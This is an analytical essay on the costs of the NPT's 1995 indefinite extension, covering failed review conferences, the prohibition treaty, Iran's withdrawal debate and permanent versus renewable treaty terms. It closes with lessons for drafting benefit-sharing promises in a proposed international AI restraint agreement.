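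The prohibition treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Its members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up an international mechanism for helping victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports. This outcome contrasts sharply with the NPT's three failed reviews, but the comparison is not quite fair because the prohibition treaty's members did not have to persuade any government that has nuclear weapons.

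The timing suggests a strong connection between the campaign to ban nuclear weapons and the failures of the NPT. The campaign grew out of conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the weapons' humanitarian effects. Austria then circulated a pledge to close what it called the legal gap on prohibition, and 107 governments had endorsed it by the end of the failed 2015 review conference. The prohibition treaty's preamble expresses concern at the slow pace of disarmament. South Africa, whose principles had made a permanent NPT easier to accept, supported the ban, and its ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo presided over the 2026 conference.

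However, most of this resentment is about Article VI and the whole history of disarmament since 1970, not specifically the 1995 bargain. Egypt, which has the strongest complaint about that bargain, voted for the text in 2017 but has not signed it.

Joining also required little change from many of the members. Most belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones and had already renounced almost everything the new treaty prohibits. They did face some pressure, including an American letter in 2020 urging governments to withdraw their ratifications. Governments that would have had to give up more often stayed out. Sweden had campaigned for disarmament for decades and voted for the treaty in 2017, but decided in 2019 not to sign and later joined NATO. Frustration with the nuclear-weapon states was widespread both among governments that joined and among those that did not, so their need for American protection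 explains much better which of them joined.

The prohibition treaty does not seem to have weakened the NPT. Its preamble calls the NPT the cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation, its members must keep at least the safeguards they already had, and no government has left the NPT after joining it. Critics reply that the new treaty should have required the Additional Protocol, and that it lets governments express their anger without putting any pressure on the states that have the weapons. These are reasonable criticisms of the treaty's design, but they are not evidence that the NPT is losing support. The prohibition treaty is more plausibly a sign that slow disarmament had already damaged its members' trust in NPT reviews.

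### Threats to leave and actual departures

The unmet promises of 1995 do not help to explain North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn. It first gave notice in 1993, two years before the promises were made. When it announced its departure in 2003, it blamed American hostility and the IAEA, and by then it had been secretly working on weapons for years.

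Iran was still a member of the treaty in late November 2026 and had not decided whether to leave. In September Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said the decision would depend on American behaviour (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). He said Iran still observed the late Ali Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons, but that he did not know what would happen in the future. Members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill at about the same time (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026).

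The pressure grew in November, when Ebrahim Azizi, chair of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said members were ready to pass a withdrawal law urgently if the country's leaders decided on it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора о нераспространении* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei answered that the treaty applied to Iran as long as Iran belonged to it. Sputnik's *伊朗外交部* (2026) adds that Rezaei had earlier linked a possible exit to new military attacks.

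Iranian politicians cite recent events as reasons to leave the treaty. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reports that Hassan Qashqavi, a senior member of parliament, questioned the treaty's value because other states had attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. The timing fits this explanation, since the debate intensified after the strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026. Leaving would hurt Iran, because it would end the legal basis of its safeguards and give its enemies a reason to attack again. This may be why Iran has threatened to leave but has not done so.

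Iran called the 1995 outcome a "conditional indefinite extension", and it could still add the broken promises to its reasons for withdrawing from the treaty. But a mention of disarmament in any notice of withdrawal would deserve little weight if the bombing of nuclear sites came first.

Polls regularly show that large majorities of South Koreans favour their country having its own nuclear weapons. Supporters point to North Korea's arsenal and to doubts about American protection. They are not asking the United States to keep its disarmament promises, and some would feel less safe if it did.

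### What researchers have found

Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, made the most careful comparison of the arguments on whether disarmament wins support for non-proliferation. He sorted them into arguments about security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. One argument about norms is that people resist rules they consider unfair, and one about domestic politics is that visible disarmament helps officials who want their own country to cooperate.

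Critics mostly deny that disarmament increases other governments' support for non-proliferation. They say the United States and Russia made very large cuts after the Cold War without any noticeable increase in that support. Some also expect American disarmament to frighten allies into building their own bombs. Knopf concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament tend, on balance, to increase support, but that so many other things affect governments' decisions that disarmament alone would not solve the treaty's problems. His conclusion is a well-informed judgment about the direction of the effect, but he weighed arguments rather than running a statistical test, so he did not estimate its size.

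In *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, Matthew Kroenig (2016) tested whether changes in the size of the American arsenal were correlated with changes in other states' behaviour, including their pursuit of nuclear weapons, their supply of sensitive nuclear technology and their votes on proliferation in the Security Council. He found no relationship. This is useful evidence against the idea that each round of cuts leads other states to do more against proliferation. It is weaker evidence about broken promises, because warhead numbers are a poor measure of whether governments think a state has kept its word. The American arsenal shrank greatly after 1995, yet many treaty members still felt cheated. The effect of its size is also hard to isolate, because there is only one American arsenal and it changed over the same decades as almost everything else in world politics.

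Related studies examine whether NPT membership itself restrains states. This effect is hard to isolate because governments with no interest in a bomb are the most willing to join, so members would be less likely to build one even if the treaty did nothing. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used each government's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They suggest that the treaty makes cheating less attractive by reducing uncertainty about what other states are doing, and that it strengthens domestic opponents of a bomb.

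Other studies have reached different results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 quantitative studies with varied findings and asks whether statistics can settle the matter. Few states have ever tried to build a bomb, and few have stayed outside the treaty, so reclassifying one or two countries can change the results a great deal. In any case, these studies measure the effect of belonging to the treaty, not the effect of the unmet promises, because states were members whether or not the promises were kept.

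*Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024) discusses Rebecca Davis Gibbons's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, which examines why Indonesia, Japan, Egypt, South Africa and Cuba accepted non-proliferation commitments. Gibbons found that American persuasion and pressure explained the concessions of Indonesia, Egypt and South Africa over the 1995 extension better than fairness did. She concludes that the United States did not need progress on disarmament to achieve its non-proliferation goals, but thinks the charge of hypocrisy could weaken the treaty as American power declines. Nicholas Miller, one of the reviewers, asked why hypocrisy would start to matter if it had not mattered before. Declining American power is a plausible reason, since resentful governments may comply only while somebody can make them, but Gibbons's warning is still a forecast.

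The interviews behind the Rotterdam meeting are also about 1995. Onderco and Nuti describe 28 interviews that researchers conducted in 2016 and 2017 with heads of delegation, chief negotiators and other participants. The researchers mainly asked how the extension came about, and the people who negotiated it are not a representative sample of the officials who later had to decide whether to cooperate.

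Public opinion research deals only with disarmament in general. Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2022) found in an American survey experiment that most respondents favoured joining the prohibition treaty, but that support fell when they read their government's objections. The experiment hardly measures resentment among states that felt cheated in 1995. To measure it, researchers would have to ask officials in many countries why they refused particular non-proliferation measures, then compare the answers with their governments' records.

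### The argument that default cost little

Barack Obama's support for disarmament offers a rough test of whether better behaviour by a nuclear-weapon state brings rewards. *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"*, published on New Paradigms Forum, the website of the former American official Christopher Ford, argues that Obama's support improved the "atmosphere" of the NPT reviews but changed no government's behaviour. It cites a Tehran summit where the Non-Aligned Movement endorsed Iran's interpretation of the treaty. Brazil also voted against new sanctions on Iran in June 2010, within two weeks of the most successful review conference in a decade. Ford's argument is serious, but a few years of partial progress may be too little to undo decades of distrust, and Obama never delivered the test ban.

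The treaty's membership is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the unmet promises did serious damage. It has grown since 1995, and only one member has left. Scheinman (2021) points out that the world had the same number of nuclear-armed states as thirty years earlier, because South Africa had given up its weapons and North Korea had acquired some. The number was far below the forecasts of the 1960s. Tom Sauer, another reviewer in the Craig and colleagues roundtable, objects that the number has risen from five when governments signed the treaty to nine today, and that an old prediction proves nothing about what the treaty achieved. He is right about the prediction. But most of that increase came from states that never joined, and no member that acquired weapons gave the 1995 promises as its reason.

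Nearly every state belongs to the treaty, which shows that the grievance has not outweighed what governments gain from the treaty or fear from its loss. But a government can feel deceived and still stay, because leaving can bring sanctions, an end to nuclear trade and suspicion from neighbours.

India and Pakistan, which had never joined the treaty, tested nuclear weapons three years after the extension. The retired officials who met in Rotterdam saw little connection between the extension and the tests. Most had worked for governments that wanted the extension, and they may have dismissed the connection too quickly. India's government told its parliament in May 1998 that the indefinite extension had left nuclear weapons permanently in the hands of five states. India had also prepared a test in late 1995 but abandoned it after American satellites detected the preparations.

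India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, long before the 1998 tests, and its new governing party had campaigned on a nuclear option. Pakistan tested because India had. Indian officials disliked the treaty's permanence and the pressure to join the test ban, one of the few 1995 promises that governments had carried out. The extension may therefore have contributed slightly to the 1998 tests, but they did not result from the broken promises.

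Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer argue the opposite in *When Is It Legitimate to Abandon the NPT?* (2022). They say that the treaty has come to protect the nuclear-weapon states' position, and that non-nuclear-weapon states could legitimately leave it to push disarmament forward. Unlike North Korea, the states they have in mind would continue to renounce nuclear weapons, as members of the prohibition treaty do.

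Their moral argument has some force, because the members gave up their power to end the NPT and have little other leverage, but the practical difficulties are greater. A standard NPT safeguards agreement lasts only while the state belongs to the NPT, so a departing government would need a new one to show that it was still keeping its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its exit would also make leaving look more respectable for a government that did want a bomb. Above all, none of the prohibition treaty's 75 parties has taken the advice to leave, and an argument that leaving would be justified is not evidence that the unmet promises are causing any state to do so.

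### Which costs the evidence supports

The clearest harm to the treaty is the loss of agreed decisions. Four of the six review conferences since 1995 have failed, and the unmet promises were central to the failures in 2005, over the commitments of 2000, and in 2015, over the delayed Middle East conference. The link is in the official record in both cases, and governments lost the rest of the text as well. The failures of 2022 and 2026 had more to do with Ukraine and Iran, although the weak disarmament language had given many delegations little reason to defend the drafts.

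This damage has limits. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 had also failed, largely over disarmament, so the reviews were already fragile before the 1995 promises. Governments have also abandoned agreed documents within a few years, which makes the absence of one less serious. But on some matters the members needed a common rule and did not get one. After North Korea left, several governments proposed a joint response to any future withdrawal, including continued inspection of equipment that a state had acquired as a member. Many non-aligned governments would not accept new limits on their right to leave while the nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals. As a result, the members still have no agreed response if Iran gives notice of withdrawal. IPS reports that Do Hung Viet, who presided over the 2026 conference, warned that by the next one in 2031 the treaty would have gone more than twenty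 years without an agreed outcome.

| Possible cost | What happened | Part played by the unmet promises | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked decisions | Four failed reviews since 1995; no agreed response to withdrawal | Central in 2005 and 2015, smaller in 2022 and 2026 | Strong |
| Rival institutions | A prohibition treaty with 75 parties | Slow disarmament was a main cause, but the 1995 texts were only part of the complaint | Strong for the cause, weak for any harm to the NPT |
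| Weaker inspection | A few important states refuse the Additional Protocol | One motive among several for Egypt; doubtful for Brazil | Limited |
| Loss of members | North Korea left; Iran is considering it | No visible part in either case | None so far |

The two stronger results both concern cooperation that members can withhold with little harm to themselves. There is hardly any sign that resentment led governments to act when doing so would have meant giving up their own security or inviting sanctions. The nuclear-weapon states could therefore break many of their promises and still keep the basic restraint they had wanted to make permanent, though they lost the other members' help in strengthening it.

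## Choosing between a permanent and a renewable treaty

The nuclear-weapon states could break their promises with few consequences, partly because the other members had no further decision to make about the treaty's duration. Under a renewable treaty, those members could have threatened to end it. That threat would have made the nuclear-weapon states keep their 1995 promises only if they had believed it, and it would have been dangerous for everyone.

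### Why treaties have end dates

In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations and found that the typical one has a fixed term. Over 80 per cent of the economic agreements had one, as did just over half of the environmental agreements. Onderco cites her finding that about half of security treaties have a limited duration, which averages five years. The NPT's initial term of 25 years was very long by comparison.

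Treaty end dates are puzzling if governments make their promises believable by binding themselves. Koremenos attributes them to uncertainty. In her model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), two governments do not know in advance how an agreement will divide the gains between them, and they learn this from experience. The more uncertain they are, the more they prefer a trial period, after which they can adjust the terms and continue indefinitely. A trial is worth less when outside events obscure the agreement's effects, a problem she calls noise. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* (2013) compares such provisions to insurance against a treaty that turns out to be disappointing.

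Koremenos used the NPT as her main case and concluded that its members "adopted the solution my model predicts". In the 1960s some European governments feared that the treaty would obstruct European integration. By 1995, after 25 years of experience with the treaty, they had learned that it did not and were ready to make it permanent.

Her theory explains the Europeans' change of mind well, but the bargaining of 1995 less well. In the model, governments renegotiate because they have learned something about the gains, and their relative bargaining power does not change. The non-aligned governments wanted to use the deadline as leverage to make others keep an earlier promise. They had also learned that Article VI was worth less to them than they had hoped, which in the model would justify adjusting the terms in their favour, but they could do that only through side bargains.

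### What changes once members consent

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) divides cooperation between states into two problems, first agreeing on the terms and then enforcing them. In 1995 the non-nuclear-weapon states had a good deal of power over the terms but almost none over enforcement. Once the treaty was permanent, its future no longer depended on whether the nuclear-weapon states kept their promises.

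The timing of some decisions fits this argument. ACRONYM's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) lists several concessions from the weeks before the conference. On 4 April Britain announced that it would withdraw its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998. Two days later Britain and France stopped insisting that a test ban allow safety tests. In June, a month after the extension, France announced that it would resume testing.

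However, France had also changed presidents in May. In August 1995, when members no longer had leverage over the treaty's duration, the United States accepted a test ban with no exemption for very small explosions. Rauf and Johnson attribute this and similar British and French decisions to the protests against French and Chinese testing. Permanent extension gave the nuclear states one less reason to keep their promises, but public pressure still had some effect.

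A short term creates the opposite problem. A government that gives up a weapons programme loses scientists and facilities that may take years to replace, so it wants to know that its neighbours will remain bound for at least that long. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, an economic study of agreements in general, reaches a similar result. In its model, governments do best to cooperate less from the start when a partner might leave.

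Bunn saw this danger in a proposal from some non-aligned governments to extend the NPT for only about two years if there was no test ban by 1995. He warned that states with the necessary expertise might spend those two years planning for a bomb in case the treaty ended. Keeping the option open could then have become common, even among governments that would have preferred that nobody did.

### Comparing the options

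A rolling extension can work in two ways, which Onderco calls "red-light" and "green-light". Under a red-light extension, such as the one in Indonesia's draft of May 1995, each new period begins automatically unless a majority votes to stop. Under a green-light extension, it begins only if a majority votes to continue.

| Option | Leverage it leaves | Certainty | Risk of accidental collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
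| Indefinite | Complaints at reviews and individual withdrawal | Highest | Lowest |
| Single 25-year term | Strong near the end, including for the nuclear-weapon states | Good at first, poor in the last years | High, because the treaty ends unless members agree on a replacement |
| Red-light rolling | Limited, because a majority must vote to stop | High | Low, because the treaty survives a deadlock |
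| Green-light rolling | Strong, because supporters need a new majority each time | Falls before every vote | Considerable, because a deadlock or poor attendance could end the treaty |
| Conditional | Strong until members meet the condition | Depends on who can meet or block the condition | High, because even a non-member might prevent success |

The single term has a hidden disadvantage for the non-nuclear-weapon states. Members could not have extended the treaty a second time, so continuing it after 2020 would have required a new treaty or an amendment. Because each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment, they would have gained a veto over the treaty's survival that they did not have in 1995.

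A conditional extension could have failed even sooner. Suppose members had agreed that the treaty would lapse unless the Conference on Disarmament completed a test ban by the end of 1996. India blocked the text there that August, so a country that had never joined the NPT could have ended the treaty. Pakistan would have had the same power over a condition about fissile material, and Israel over one about the Middle East zone. A vaguer condition would have avoided this, but members would then have argued about whether it had been met.

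### Who would have had leverage in 2020

Under Indonesia's proposal, members could first have ended the treaty in 2020, with the votes of 96 of the 191 members. Critics of the nuclear-weapon states had enough votes, since 122 governments had voted for the text of the prohibition treaty in 2017. But supporting that text had required little of most of them, whereas ending the NPT would have released their own neighbours from the promise not to build nuclear weapons.

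Members' behaviour since then suggests that few would have voted to end the treaty. SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026) reports that even after the third failed review in a row, delegations used their closing statements to emphasise the treaty's value. It attributes this to governments still wanting assurance that others will not build a bomb. Diplomats can praise a treaty in public while bargaining hard over it, but the nuclear-weapon states would still have had good reason to doubt that 96 governments would end it.

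Under a green-light extension, supporters would have needed 96 votes to continue the treaty, and undecided governments could have demanded concessions in return for theirs. Some would have asked for something other than disarmament. Egypt would probably have raised the Middle East zone again, while Iran might have asked for relief from the sanctions that the United States restored in 2018. Lee and Nacht's *Challenges to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* lists great-power competition, nationalism and the spread of nuclear technology among the strains on the treaty, and each would have given some government a reason to bargain.

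A renewable treaty would have given American allies leverage too, and they might have used a vote to ask for more nuclear protection, which is hard to combine with faster disarmament. SWP points out that the governments now debating whether to acquire nuclear weapons are mainly American allies, not the ones that complain most about the treaty's inequality.

The members might also have missed a renewal vote. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the review conference due in April 2020 until August 2022. If they had missed a vote planned for spring 2020, a red-light extension would have carried the treaty on to 2045, and its critics would have had no chance to end it before then. Under a green-light extension, the treaty might have lapsed. The members could probably have found a way to vote remotely, but in 1995 they did not adopt rules for voting in person until the day before the decision.

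A vote in 2020 also would not have put much pressure on the governments that defaulted first. The talks on fissile material were supposed to begin in 1995. George W. Bush abandoned some of the 2000 commitments within two years, and he would have had little reason to worry about a vote more than a decade after he left office. A 25-year period gives members leverage mainly in its last few years, which is when the concessions listed by ACRONYM appeared.

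### An example with numbers

Suppose, only for illustration, that one side values the treaty at 100 and would lose 8 by keeping a promise it has made. It keeps the promise only if breaking it would raise the chance of non-renewal by more than 8 percentage points, because a rise of 8 points is an expected loss of 8.

The promisor's incentive to keep its word depends on how much breaking it would raise the chance that the treaty fails. If that chance is 20 per cent whatever the promisor does, it gains 8 by breaking its promise. If breaking the promise raises the chance from 2 to 12 per cent, the promisor does better by keeping it. A chaotic renewal process can therefore endanger the treaty without making anyone more likely to keep their promises.

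The other side values the treaty at 60 and the promise at 10, so a permanent treaty with a broken promise is worth 60 to it. If renewal is certain to secure the promise but adds a risk *q* of accidental collapse, a renewable treaty is worth 60 × (1 − *q*) + 10. The renewable treaty is therefore better for that side only if *q* is below one in six.

Two assumptions favorable to renewal raise that limit. The first is that the other side keeps the benefit of the promise even if the treaty collapses, as it might if the promisor had already dismantled some warheads. If the benefit disappeared with the treaty, the limit would be one in seven. The second is that renewal always works. If it raised the chance of delivery by only half as much, the expected gain would be 5 instead of 10, and the limit would fall to one in twelve.

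The threat to end the treaty is also weak. After a default, the other side has already lost 10. If it ended the treaty, it would lose another 60 without recovering the 10, so a promisor that understands this will expect renewal whatever it does. The threat could still deter a default, because the promisor needs to see only an extra 8 per cent chance that an angry majority would carry it out.

#### Smaller penalties

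A penalty is more credible when it does less harm to those who impose it. Suppose the members could respond to a default by renewing the treaty for five years instead of 25, and the extra uncertainty would mean a loss of 12 for the promisor and 4 for the other side. The other side would have reason to do this if it expected the shorter term to raise the chance of getting the promise, worth 10, by more than 40 percentage points. The promisor would keep its word if it thought the penalty more than two-thirds likely, because its expected loss from defaulting would then exceed the 8 it loses by keeping the promise. To have the same effect, the smaller penalty has to be much more likely than the end of the treaty, but it can be, because the other side can have good reason to impose it.

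The members could probably not have changed the length of the renewal periods later under Article X.2. Bunn thought that the 1995 conference could authorise a later one to stop a series of periods, but choosing a new length would look much like a second extension decision. The drafters would have had to provide for it in 1968. Five-year renewals would also bring back the danger of hedging, so the members would need to return to a long term once the promisor kept its promise.

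The treaty has no formal penalties. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, argues that governments left them out on purpose, understanding that they could still punish violators informally. In her sample, only 8 of 47 security agreements had formal punishment provisions. Informal punishment works reasonably well for a powerful country, which can impose sanctions on a government that seeks a bomb, but Fiji or Senegal can do very little to the United States or Russia on its own. The non-nuclear states, which had been promised disarmament, therefore needed written penalties more than the nuclear powers did.

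### Whether the members were right to give up renewal

Supporters of permanence argued that an approaching end date would encourage governments to hedge, and South Africa's new government shared this fear. The argument is strong against a two-year extension but weaker against a 25-year one, since the treaty's membership grew to 178 during its first 25 years even though it had an end date. The danger would have been greatest in the last years of each period, particularly under a green-light extension.

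They also argued that the nuclear-weapon states might have rejected conditions. The risk was real because Washington opposed any condition and maintained that the treaty would continue even if the conference decided nothing. A government that insisted on conditions could have ended up with neither the conditions nor the promises. But a rolling extension was not a condition, and 90 votes would have been enough to adopt it. ACRONYM's account of the talks on voting rules shows that delegates assumed a rolling extension was many governments' second choice.

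A third reply was that 25 years of a limited treaty had not produced disarmament. The critics could answer that they had been unable to use their power until 1995, because the earlier reviews could not decide the treaty's duration. That answer is fair, but it also weakens the case for their own proposal, which would have made them wait another 25 years.

A permanent treaty still lets individual members leave. Rauf and Johnson report that Dhanapala warned that several developing countries might leave in protest at the next review if the nuclear-weapon states made no sincere effort to keep the 1995 promises. No developing country left in protest. Threatening to leave is more useful to a country that could build a bomb. Völkerrechtsblog's *Wind of (Nuclear) Change* (2026) argues that Germany could lawfully leave the NPT in certain circumstances, or give up that freedom in exchange for firmer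 security guarantees. Permanence thus left the most leverage with American allies that could build a bomb, and very little with the non-aligned governments that cared most about disarmament.

Bunn, who wanted the treaty to last, recommended automatic 25-year periods unless a very large majority favoured permanence by the beginning of 1995, because he feared that a narrow victory for permanence would drive its opponents out of the treaty. By his test the members should have chosen the rolling extension, since permanence did not yet have even a bare majority that January. The rolling extension would have provided some insurance with little risk of collapse, as long as renewal was automatic. But it would probably not have secured the 1995 promises, because most of the breaches came long before the first period would have ended in 2020, and the threat to end the treaty was hard to believe.

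The non-nuclear-weapon states might have gained more by delaying their consent to permanence. In the example, if renewal secures the promise but adds a 5 per cent risk of accidental collapse, the treaty is worth 87 to the promisor, after subtracting 8 for keeping the promise, and 67 to the other side. If the promisor keeps its promise first and the other side then agrees to permanence, the values rise to 92 and 70, so both do better. The promisor does best, at 100, if the treaty becomes permanent and it breaks its promise, which is roughly the outcome the nuclear-weapon states got on fissile material.

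In 1994, Bunn thought there might not be enough votes to do anything except recess the extension conference while governments continued to negotiate the test ban. They finished negotiating in September 1996, so the recess would have had to last about sixteen months, and lawyers would have disagreed about whether the treaty was still in force. Members could have waited that long for a test ban, but waiting for five governments to eliminate their nuclear weapons would have taken too long.

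## Drafting side promises for an AI restraint agreement

Under an AI restraint agreement, states would limit the development of advanced AI. Many countries would have to forgo a capability that a few already have, and they would probably want something in return, as the non-nuclear-weapon states did in 1995. No such agreement exists, but researchers have published proposals detailed enough to compare with the 1995 package.

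*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty text. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Superintelligence means AI much more intelligent than humans at every mental task. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder treaty, under which companies could keep developing large models unless public testing bodies judged the risk unacceptable. Both treaties would regulate models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

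### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI. The usual reasons for the comparison are that both technologies have civilian and military uses and could do harm on a global scale. Hatz concludes that the differences between them make it unwise to copy nuclear institutions directly, but that nuclear history still offers useful concepts and warnings.

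One of those warnings is about fairness. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A simultaneous halt to AI development could look similar because it would freeze the American lead over China, which Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes is about seven months. American critics might make the opposite complaint, that a halt would lose the United States its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan.

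Unlike the nuclear-weapon states, the leading AI powers would accept the same limit as everyone else. But they would keep most of the world's AI chips and the models they had already trained, so the agreement would still be unequal.

The speed of AI progress is a bigger difference. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After three years, a developer would need only a twenty-seventh of the original amount, and after 25 years, if the trend somehow continued, less than one part in 800 billion. A limit on computation fixed for 25 years, the length of the NPT's first term, would therefore be useless.

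Governments owned the nuclear weapons they bargained over in 1995, but companies own most of the leading AI models. Limits on AI are also harder to define than the NPT's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight AI proposals. Only four would ban training above a set amount of compute, and the highest of these limits is a thousand times the lowest.

Inspectors would also find some things harder to check. Hatz reports that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that anyone can copy a trained model once its developer releases it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several international proposals, including Belfield's chip agreement modelled on the NPT, and finds that they depend on monitoring technology that is not yet good enough.

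But the drafters of an AI agreement would have two advantages over those of 1995. Some rewards, such as access to computing, can arrive in instalments that both sides can measure. The drafters would also have no existing treaty to amend, so they could write the promises into the agreement itself. The 1995 record strongly supports doing so. Some of the other recommendations in this section rest only on bargaining theory or on an analogy between nuclear weapons and AI.

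### What to promise

Several of the 1995 promises were so vague that nobody could show a government had broken them. The published AI agreements are even vaguer about benefits. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the parties' aim "to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems" appears only in the preamble.

Article VI of that draft is more concrete. It would set a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between members and a presumption of denial for sales to outsiders. The commentary describes the right to make and own chips as an incentive to join. But permission to buy chips is worth little to a country that cannot afford them, and no member would have to sell any. The article would also let the coalition's governing council limit global chip production.

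Scholefield and colleagues call benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives for states to join, yet their list of recommended provisions includes neither. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, as Hatz describes it, gives benefits a larger role. Leading states would regulate their own AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries outside the arrangement. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the international agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons already attract members by helping them with peaceful uses.

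Drafters could promise money, chips, remote access to computers or finished services such as a medical model. Money is easy to count, but it does not guarantee that anyone will sell computing to the recipient. Chips are more useful, but the supplier cannot easily take them back, and the recipient might later use them for prohibited training. Remote access avoids this problem, but the supplier can switch it off. Finished services are the safest for the supplier but give the recipient the least independence.

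The 1995 record shows that the text should state an amount and a unit for any reward it promises. The case for offering remote access to chips rather than the chips themselves rests only on an analogy with suppliers who sell reactor fuel but not the plants that make it.

### Who has to deliver

In 1995 governments promised results that only the Conference on Disarmament or their successors could deliver. An AI agreement could repeat this mistake, because a government that promises access to computing power may own very little of it.

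Scher and colleagues make each state responsible for what happens in its territory. As precedents, they cite the American laws that made companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. They also suggest that the US government could use eminent domain to take control of chips. These powers would help a government locate and monitor chips, but it would need other arrangements to give foreigners access to the chips.

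The government making the promise could buy the access from companies, with money the legislature would have to approve every year, or require companies to provide it as a condition of their licences, which could lead to years in court. Companies might also sign contracts directly with the receiving countries. That would make the promise less dependent on elections, but a bankrupt or uncooperative company would be hard to replace.

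Drafters should require the supplying state to pass the necessary law and set aside several years of funding before the other members' restraint begins. The 1995 record supports this, because American support for the test ban depended on which administration was in office.

### When delivery is due

The only disarmament goal of 1995 with a firm deadline was finishing the text of a test ban, and governments met that deadline. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets many deadlines for restraint. Members would have 120 days to find their larger groups of chips, move them to declared sites and register them. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A state under suspicion would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's request. The draft sets no deadline for providing any benefit, which repeats an imbalance of 1995, when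 the promises on inspection were the most precise.

To keep later promises from drifting, Maas and Villalobos recommend a broad first agreement that lists the more detailed agreements to follow and sets a timetable for negotiating each, according to Scholefield and colleagues. The timetable would make delays visible, but negotiators could still miss every date without consequences, as happened with fissile material.

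The order of the steps matters as much as the dates. If the supplier delivers everything first, the others may take the benefits and refuse the limit, but if they accept a permanent limit first, they lose their leverage. Drafters can reduce the risk to both sides at each stage by dividing their obligations into small steps, with the first instalment of computing access due when members register their chips and the second when inspectors confirm the register. Theory supports this arrangement, but it was not tested in 1995 because the members consented all at once.

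### Who judges

In 1995 the members did not appoint anyone to decide whether a nuclear-weapon state had kept its disarmament promises. Scher and colleagues would have an Executive Council judge compliance with their agreement. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

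The two countries could also amend any part of the agreement without the consent of the other members, who could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Non-nuclear-weapon states had far more power in 1995, when they held nearly all the votes on the NPT's future. Scher and colleagues defend their council because it reflects where power over AI lies. A small council could certainly act faster, but it would be poorly placed to judge whether its own members had kept their promises.

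Scholefield and colleagues give the main decisions to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. These institutes would set the limit on training compute and decide whether a model was too dangerous to continue. They have the expertise for that work, but judging whether a country has received its computing access requires different skills and more independence from the supplier.

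The IAEA's board is a better model for this purpose. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of its 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and all member states elect the other 22. A similar board could judge whether a supplier had delivered the computing access it promised, with the supplier unable to vote on its own case. The board would not need new monitoring technology, because recipients can count the hours they receive and compare their figures with the supplier's. The 1995 record supports naming a judge, but I recommend copying the IAEA's board only by analogy.

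### What default should trigger

A government that broke a 1995 disarmament promise faced nothing worse than criticism at the next review. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, if a member broke the training limit, the council could demand extra monitoring, make the member give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. But a supplier that provided no benefits would probably not violate the agreement, since the draft does not oblige it to provide any.

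This could leave a disappointed member worse off than the states that accepted the NPT's extension in 1995. If it responded to a broken promise by resuming prohibited training, the agreement would permit the other members to attack it. A state that expected this would have good reason not to join.

Automatic consequences would reduce the imbalance, because the supplier could not block them after defaulting. The agreement could first compensate the recipients from a reserve. If the shortfall continued, the supplier could lose privileges, such as easy approval to buy chips. Relaxing the training limit would be more dangerous, and ending the agreement would punish everybody.

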